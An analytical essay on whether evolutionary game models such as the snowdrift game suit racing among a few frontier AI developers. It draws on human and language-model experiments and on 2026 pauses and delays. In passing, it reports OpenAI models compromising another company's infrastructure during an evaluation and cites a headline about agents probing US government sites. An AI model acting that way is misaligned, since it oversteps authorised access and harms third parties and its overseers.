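To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with restrainers, racers, conditional restrainers and *conditional racers*, who start with an unsafe move and then copy their rival's last move. When payoffs strongly influence who copies whom, racers dominate at the 10% cap, conditional racers at 60% and conditional restrainers at 90%. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this version of the model. The table compares its predictions with how people played.

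| Cap on risk | Unsafe play, strong selection | Unsafe play, people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56% |

The model predicts that almost all unsafe play disappears between the 60% and 90% caps, but people's play did not change between them. The model fits much better when payoffs have little influence. In the best fit, a player has a 62% chance of copying someone who earned 50 units more, compared with 50% if payoffs had no influence, and tries a random strategy 5% of the time. That much noise keeps all four strategies in use at every cap, which makes moderate amounts of unsafe play easy to reproduce. The fit also uses only three numbers, one for each cap, and Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing how people had behaved.

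The experiment could not show whether people imitate successful players, because each person played one race against one rival and never saw how anyone else had done.

### Is the experimental race a snowdrift game?

Over nine rounds, two restrainers each earn 9 units and half the prize, for a total of 59. A restrainer who meets a racer earns 5.4 units and none of the prize. A racer earns 121.6 against a restrainer and 68 against another racer. Both racer payoffs are multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

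| Cap on risk | Restrainer meets restrainer | Racer meets restrainer | Restrainer meets racer | Racer meets racer | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Racing |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Matching |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Matching |

Fernández Domingos and Han make this comparison and find that racing is always the better choice if the cap is below 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, players do best by matching each other, and above 92.1%, restraint is always the better choice.

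The race is not a snowdrift game under their thresholds, though they do not address that question. Racing does better than restraint against a restrainer only if the cap is below 51.5%, and restraint does better than racing against a racer only if the cap is above 92.1%. No cap satisfies both conditions, so a population of restrainers and racers never has a stable mix. At the two higher caps, 60% and 90%, the population instead has a tipping point, at 68% and 3% restrainers respectively.

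Conditional strategies complicate this answer a little. At the 90% cap, restrainers and conditional racers have payoffs in the snowdrift order. With no other strategies present, they would settle at about 4% restrainers, but conditional restrainers earn more than either and would take over. Under the same payoff rules, a mix of conditional restrainers and conditional racers can survive against all four strategies at caps between about 61% and 65%, which the experiment did not use. In the middle of that range, though, switching between the two changes a player's payoff by only about 1 unit in a race worth up to 60. With as much noise as in the best-fitting model, this difference would have almost no effect.

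### Language models in races of two to five

Pham and colleagues gave the same race to language models and extended it to larger groups. If k of N players work safely in a round, each safe player earns

b/[k + s(N − k)] − c

and each unsafe player earns

sb/[k + s(N − k)],

with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. The prize is still 100, and players who tie for the lead split it equally. The market does not grow with the number of players, so five safe players each lose 0.2 units per round and depend on their share of the prize.

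This makes restraint much harder to sustain. The table shows the snowdrift test's gains from switching, calculated with Pham and colleagues' payoff rule for players who always restrain or always race.

| Players | Universal restraint is stable above a cap of | Tipping point at a 90% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.5% | 3% restrainers |
| 3 | 68.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 77.7% | 69% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 85% |

In groups of three to five, a player whose rivals all race never gains by restraining, so these races are not snowdrift games either. At the 60% cap, two players do best by matching each other, while in larger groups a player always does better by racing. At the 90% cap, a population playing in pairs reaches universal restraint from almost any starting point, but one playing in groups of five does so only if more than 85% of players restrain at the start.

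The language models did not follow this pattern. Pham and colleagues ran groups of three, four and five copies of two small OpenAI models, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and cap. As the groups grew, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, with no steady trend in either. The cap also made little difference: GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 80% and 89% in all nine combinations of group size and cap. Changing the group size also changes the payoffs and the length of the prompt, and Pham and colleagues ran no matching two-player races, so they do not claim to have measured the effect of adding a competitor.

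The wording of the prompt mattered far more. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe play in these larger groups fell to about 3% when the prompt described the company's executive as averse to risk, and rose to about 99% when it described the executive as fond of risk. Changing one sentence of the prompt can therefore produce almost any mix of restrainers and racers in a race simulated with such models.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 41 questions in several wordings and collected 685 answers. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always read the single-round payoffs correctly. It was much less accurate at reconstructing the state of a race (37%), updating that state (22%) and calculating expected payoffs (17%). The audit covered only this model, so how well the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models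 understood the race is unknown, even though their choices make up most of the results.

In two-player races, unsafe play over the first five rounds averaged 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the play that the payoffs favor. It raced in nearly every decision at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest, and its 33% average matches racing at only one of the three caps. However, it played against a copy of itself, which makes it much easier for both players to arrive at the same choice.

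Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the language models, prompts and settings they tested. Even a larger study of this kind would show how particular language models respond to a description of a race, but not how a population of developers evolves, because the models did not copy more successful players between races.

### What a test of the stable mix would need

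Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of human and language-model players into eleven common patterns, and found people in all eleven. That variety could come from a stable mix of strategies, or from confusion, guesswork or different expectations about the rival. Each person played only one race, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. An experiment that could would have to let people play repeatedly with new partners and see how others had done, starting some populations with many restrainers and others with few. If a stable mix exists, both kinds of population should move toward the same share of restrainers.

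The payoffs would also have to change. Suppose that one restrainer were enough to prevent a disaster, but that if both players raced, they had a 90% chance of losing everything. With a prize of 100, racing would still always be the better choice, because even against a racer it would earn 6.8 on average, while restraint would earn only 5.4. The race becomes a snowdrift game only if the prize is below 72. A prize of 50 gives a stable mix with about 3% restrainers, and with no prize the share rises to 22%.

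None of the AI race studies described here has run such an experiment. Their results are evidence about races in which the winner takes nearly everything and restraint protects only the player who restrains. A forecaster who believes that one developer's restraint could protect all the others has to rely on the volunteer's dilemma and hawk-dove experiments instead.

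## Judging whether the method suits a handful of AI developers

The replicator equation assumes many interchangeable players who meet in random groups, play often, copy whoever earns more and face fixed payoffs. The leading AI developers of 2026 don't fit any of these assumptions. Some of the mismatches are easy to fix in the model, but others mean that a mix of restrainers and racers is the wrong thing to forecast.

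### Few players, and unequal ones

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four leading laboratories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Restraint probably hurts some of them more than others. Anthropic went public in November 2026, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would stay private that year because it had too much safety work to do.

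With so few players, the infinite-population share can be badly wrong, as the calculations for small populations showed. Inequality between developers adds a stranger problem. Suppose developers A, B and C play the volunteer's dilemma, where every restrainer bears the full cost of restraint, and success is worth 1 to each of them. In the equilibrium where all three randomize, each must do equally well by restraining and by racing, so the chance that both of its rivals race must equal its own cost of restraint.

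| Developer | Cost of restraint | Chance that both rivals race | Probability that it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 40% | 13% |
| B | 0.5 | 50% | 31% |
| C | 0.6 | 60% | 42% |

In this equilibrium, developer A gives up the least by restraining, yet it is the least likely to restrain. B and C give up more, so they are willing to restrain only if their rivals often race, which means A must race often. The equilibrium is not a sound basis for forecasting how real companies will behave, and it is also unstable when each player learns separately.

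An analyst can fix this by listing the gains from switching separately for each developer and looking for stable divisions of roles. In this example, any of the three could be the lone restrainer. If C's cost rose above 1, C would race even when nobody else held back, so only A or B could be the lone restrainer.

### The same rivals every time

In the model, each group is newly drawn from a large population, but the frontier companies face the same rivals every time and respond to them individually. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay on September 12, 2026, Musk endorsed it about an hour later, Altman within two and a half hours and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind within nine, according to Berkowitz.

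Who belongs in the group also depends on how long restraint lasts. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). For a six-week delay, the group might therefore be the four American companies. For a two-year pause, it has to include Chinese developers as well, because they would have time to overtake the American ones.

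In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. On that view, even a complete agreement among American companies would leave out players who matter. Since the number of players to model depends on how long the restraint must last, a modeller should choose that length first.

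A modeller can represent fixed rivals by setting both the group size and the population size to the number of developers, and by adding strategies that react to what particular rivals did last time. Averages over many groups are then meaningless because there is only one group, and the model instead produces a set of possible histories for that group.

### Few trials, and no lessons from a disaster

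OpenAI halted development in July 2026 and again in September, and expects to do so again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That is frequent for a company, but far fewer than the 50 to 2,000 chances to change strategy that Zheng and colleagues' simulated players had.

Having few trials slows learning, but a disaster that ends the game is worse because it removes the evidence that would have favored restraint. If everyone races, suppose there is a 2% chance per round of a disaster in which each developer loses 10, and that one restrainer can prevent it by giving up 0.05 per round. A lone restrainer then gains an average of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 per round compared with racing. Yet developers who all race have an 82% chance of getting through ten rounds unharmed. If one of them had held back during those rounds, it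 would have earned less than its rivals, and players who learn from results would copy the racers. In the other 18% of cases, the disaster ends the game before anyone can learn from it.

This is a snowdrift game in expected payoffs but a prisoner's dilemma in the payoffs players actually experience, so imitation would lead all players to race, even in a large population.

Modelers can fix this by using expected payoffs and letting players revise their estimates of the risk after near misses and tests. OpenAI seems to have reasoned this way. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites two developments behind the growing risks. One was a July incident in which OpenAI's models compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation. The other was early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach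 OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Astra result warned of harm that had not happened yet, and a model in which players only copy past winners cannot represent such a warning.

### What developers copy

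Companies do copy one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top" and adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. This is fairly close to imitation of success, with talented staff as the payoff.

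Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises two doubts. Job candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it helps recruitment. A leading company also induces its rivals to race toward more powerful AI. An imitator can therefore copy both the leader's speed and its safety practices, whereas a player in the model copies one or the other.

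Developers also copy a practice before they can know whether it benefits them. Amodei's September essay proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made the same commitment by September 16. That was within four days of the essay, too soon to observe any benefit from the practice.

An AI developer that copied whatever the stock market rewarded would have learned opposite lessons in September and November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day in November that it announced its training delay, according to ABC News. But shares in listed AI companies had fallen by as much as 13% after the September calls for a slowdown, according to Huxiu's *曾经拼命加速的AI巨头，终于开始怕AI了* (2026), a Chinese article reposted from social media. Neither movement isolates the effect of restraint, and Anthropic's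 shares had been trading for less than two weeks at the time.

The forecast depends heavily on how developers are assumed to decide, since five developers can end up with no restrainers under imitation and one under best response. Until there is better evidence of how companies decide, a forecast should give the result for both rules.

### Payoffs that keep moving

In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts in response in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The most bullish forecaster had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. All of them now expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A change of that size raises both the reward for racing and the danger, so it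 could move the cost-to-benefit ratio in either direction.

If the stable share of restrainers keeps falling, the actual share lags behind it. Near the five-player mix of 26% restrainers, the actual share closes about a fifth of its distance from the stable share per unit of time. If the stable share falls by 2 percentage points per unit, the actual share ends up about 10 points above it, because a fifth of 10 is 2. A forecast that used the stable share would then be about 10 points too low, even if the stable share were calculated correctly.

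Whether a developer gains or loses by switching between restraint and racing is less likely to change over time than the predicted mix of restrainers and racers. A modeller can calculate the signs of these gains for several dates, such as before and after AI takes over most research, and report which signs stay the same. If any change, the game itself changes, and the modeller should say when.

### What the method still offers

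Evolutionary models can narrow down the equilibria that ordinary game theory leaves open. The volunteer's dilemma with five identical players has 31 Nash equilibria. In five of them, one player restrains and the other four race. In the other 26, two or more players randomize and any others race. If each player learns from its own experience according to the replicator equation, all 26 are unstable, and only the five with a lone restrainer can last.

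In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander writes that social scientists are interested in the method partly because of this problem of choosing among equilibria. He also mentions that traditional theory demands too much rationality and doesn't explain how behavior changes. Both points apply to companies. An AI developer plans, but it can't calculate the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs nobody has measured.

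Selection can also work through growth, without any copying. Successful developers attract staff and money, and Anthropic's stock market debut raised $81 billion. If strategies spread because the companies that use them grow, the share x should measure the industry's resources instead of the number of companies. Suppose restrainers start with half of all computing power and increase theirs by 50% a year, while racers double theirs every year. The restrainers' share falls to 43% after one year and 36% after two, even though no company has changed strategy.

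This reading removes one difficulty of small numbers, because the share of computing power can take any value even with only five developers. But the groups still aren't random, and the share doesn't show whether any company will hold back at a critical moment. A forecaster who wants to know that still needs to model the companies' decisions.

### Players who plan and negotiate

Employees of AI companies constantly discuss the game they are in, which simulated players can't do. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, described intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone together, which would in effect change the game.

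Developers who plan ahead can sustain outcomes that are impossible in a model with only two fixed strategies. In the five-player shared-cost example, each developer gets 0.9 per round if all restrain, but any one of them could get 1 by racing. If they expect to meet again, they can agree that whoever races first must be the only restrainer from then on, getting just 0.5 per round. The threat is credible because when only one developer restrains, nobody can gain by switching strategy.

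Let δ be the weight that a developer gives to the next round relative to the current one. Racing brings 1 now and 0.5 in each later round, while restraint brings 0.9 every time. Restraint is the better choice if

0.9 > (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.5,

which means that δ must be greater than 0.2. All five can then hold back indefinitely, as long as they can see one another's choices. If a developer thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the race will be over before the next round, δ is below 0.2 and the agreement fails. Forecasts of very rapid progress can therefore weaken an agreement even if nobody's costs or benefits have changed.

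Huxiu reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had held private talks since July about a body to set industry standards, but had not agreed on one by mid-September. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, Hassabis favored self-regulation like that of American stockbrokers, and Altman preferred that the laboratories start on their own.

Negotiation may also be legally risky. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. If companies fear such suits, the payoffs should include the added legal risk of holding back together rather than alone.

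Evolutionary reasoning can still be useful for players who plan. The agreement above is one of many that foresight could sustain, and history and habit may decide which one the developers reach. But the model needs to include strategies such as "hold back while the others do", because a model with only restrainers and racers leaves out the kind of agreement the companies are trying to negotiate.

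### Objections from philosophy and economics

In biology, payoffs are offspring. Alexander asks what they are in models of culture, and observes that many such models need a quantity, such as money, that everyone wants more of and that can be compared between people. AI developers don't obviously have one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes looking at AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses". If Anthropic gives up revenue for safety, it may consider that a success even though a rival that looks only at revenue would consider it a failure.

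The objection is serious for models in which developers imitate each other. It is weaker for best-response models, because each developer judges its options by its own standards, although the modeller still has to guess what those standards are.

Alexander also discusses whether evolutionary explanations of social behavior are relevant. A model can show that a behavior could have spread by copying, but the behavior may have arisen in some other way. A common reply is that the model explains why a behavior persists, however it began. For example, Anthropic might have started to hold back out of conviction, and an evolutionary model could still be used to study whether competition would end that restraint. But a model that explains only persistence can't predict which developers will start to hold back.

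In *The evolutionary turn in game theory* (2001), the economist Robert Sugden argued that economists had replaced ideally rational players with players who learn, but had kept much of their old way of working. He objected that a theory of learning needs evidence about how people learn. Laboratory experiments, including those by Oprea and colleagues and by Duffy and Hopkins, have since supplied some of that evidence. But their subjects were individuals who repeatedly made the same small decision, so Sugden's criticism still applies to models of companies that make a few very large decisions.

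### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

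OpenAI responded the same day. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They proposed that all laboratories accept shared limits, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each step up. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argued cautious laboratories would fall behind without shared rules, and said its own September pause had hurt its competitive position. The proposal left open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

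In a model by Lifland and the AI Futures Project, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

Anthropic's second commitment may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers can keep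 using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates make it hard to classify Anthropic as a restrainer or a racer. The company held back in its training schedule, but METR estimates that it was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, so the delay is only part of what it is giving up.

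### Would a snowdrift model have predicted the delay?

Anthropic's delay in November fits the snowdrift model's prediction that some developer will hold back. At the five-player mix, at least one developer restrains 78% of the time, and once roles have settled, exactly one always does. But many other models also allow for an occasional restrainer, so the delay does little to distinguish between them. The snowdrift model also could not have predicted which developer would hold back or when.

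One restrainer among five developers is 20%, close to the predicted 26%, but this is very weak evidence for the prediction. If each of five developers restrains independently with probability 26%, the chance that exactly one does so is 39%. That chance is still 20% if the probability of restraint is only 5%, and 16% if it is 50%. A standard 95% confidence interval for one restrainer out of five runs from 0.5% to 72%. The count also depends on the dates chosen, because OpenAI paused too, earlier in the year.

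The small size of the benefit is a bigger problem for the snowdrift explanation. In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that a one-year delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and that shorter delays help in proportion. A delay of two and a half days would then lower it by 0.07 points. For that benefit alone, Anthropic should hold back only if it gives up less than 0.07% of what it would lose in a catastrophe.

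The delay could still benefit everyone by making the next model safer or harder to steal, which the AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't measure. But if each developer's models are a separate source of danger, the race resembles the earlier example of independent risks, which was a snowdrift game only when restraint required a larger sacrifice as more rivals held back.

Several other explanations fit at least as well, and they differ in what they imply about rivals.

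| Explanation | Why Anthropic would hold back | What rivals would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift game | Nobody else is protecting everyone | Race with less worry |
| Matching game | Others have held back or are likely to | Hold back as well |
| Private risk | Its own model could damage the company | Decide according to their own risks |
| Political pressure | Voluntary action may prevent stricter laws | Make similar announcements while the pressure lasts |
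| Reputation | Staff, customers or investors reward it | Copy whatever earned the reward |

The private-risk explanation fits the stated terms best. Amodei made the length of the delay depend on Anthropic's own progress on safety, and StanislavKrym's quotation contains no condition about rivals' actions. OpenAI's pauses also followed problems with its own models. A developer that would hold back regardless of what its rivals did is not playing a snowdrift game, even if its restraint helps them.

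Political pressure is also a plausible reason for the delay. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals would look like an attempt at regulatory capture. The delay meets that challenge, and Amodei announced it in an essay that proposes legislation.

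Pauses, commitments and endorsements clustered in the second half of 2026, which gives some support to the idea that companies match each other's behavior. But all the companies faced the same news and the same politicians, and that could have produced the cluster without any of them responding to the others. Agreeing in public also commits a company to little.

The training schedules of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI will be better evidence. If these companies speed up because Anthropic is waiting, that will support the snowdrift explanation. If they delay their own runs without an incident, that will support matching. A single case will not settle the question, because each company may have planned its schedule long before November 30.

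### Choosing a model

The choice depends mainly on how many players can affect the outcome and how they learn.

1. Define the act of restraint and how long it lasts, then list everyone whose choice could change the result in that time. Write each player's gains from switching separately unless there is good reason to think that they are equal.

2. Use an evolutionary model if there are at least several dozen similar players who reconsider often and can see how others have done. The many companies that build products on top of frontier models, and have to decide how thoroughly to test them, might qualify. The replicator equation is a reasonable start if they also meet in changing groups that are small compared with the population.

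3. For a handful of developers, model them by name. Five developers with two choices each have only 32 possible combinations, and a spreadsheet can check whether anyone would gain by switching in each. Then add promises, conditional strategies and the order in which the developers move. Learning rules are still useful here for judging which stable combinations the players might reach.

4. Repeat the calculation with one developer more and one fewer, with shared and with full costs, and with imitation and best response. Vary how many must hold back for restraint to succeed, and start from both high and low levels of restraint. Add a strategy that restrains only while others do. Report any change that alters the signs of the gains or the number of restrainers, even if the preferred version seems much more likely.

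5. Before looking at a real case, write down what each explanation implies about who will hold back, when, and how rivals will respond. An explanation that would have fitted any response has not passed a test.

Some forecasts deserve distrust whatever model produced them. A forecast that gives a percentage of developers is hard to interpret, because five companies can't be 26% restrainers and the figure could refer to fixed roles, changing choices or a share of the industry's resources. A randomized equilibrium among unequal companies can assign the most restraint to the company that would lose the most by holding back. A forecast of high restraint in a game with a tipping point needs evidence that enough developers already hold back. A forecast that relies on developers learning from experience should not assume they can learn from a disaster that nobody would survive.

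A more useful forecast for five developers might be that one or two will delay a major training run in the next year, with the names of the most likely ones and the reasons. It should also include the probability that none will, because the shared danger would then go unaddressed.
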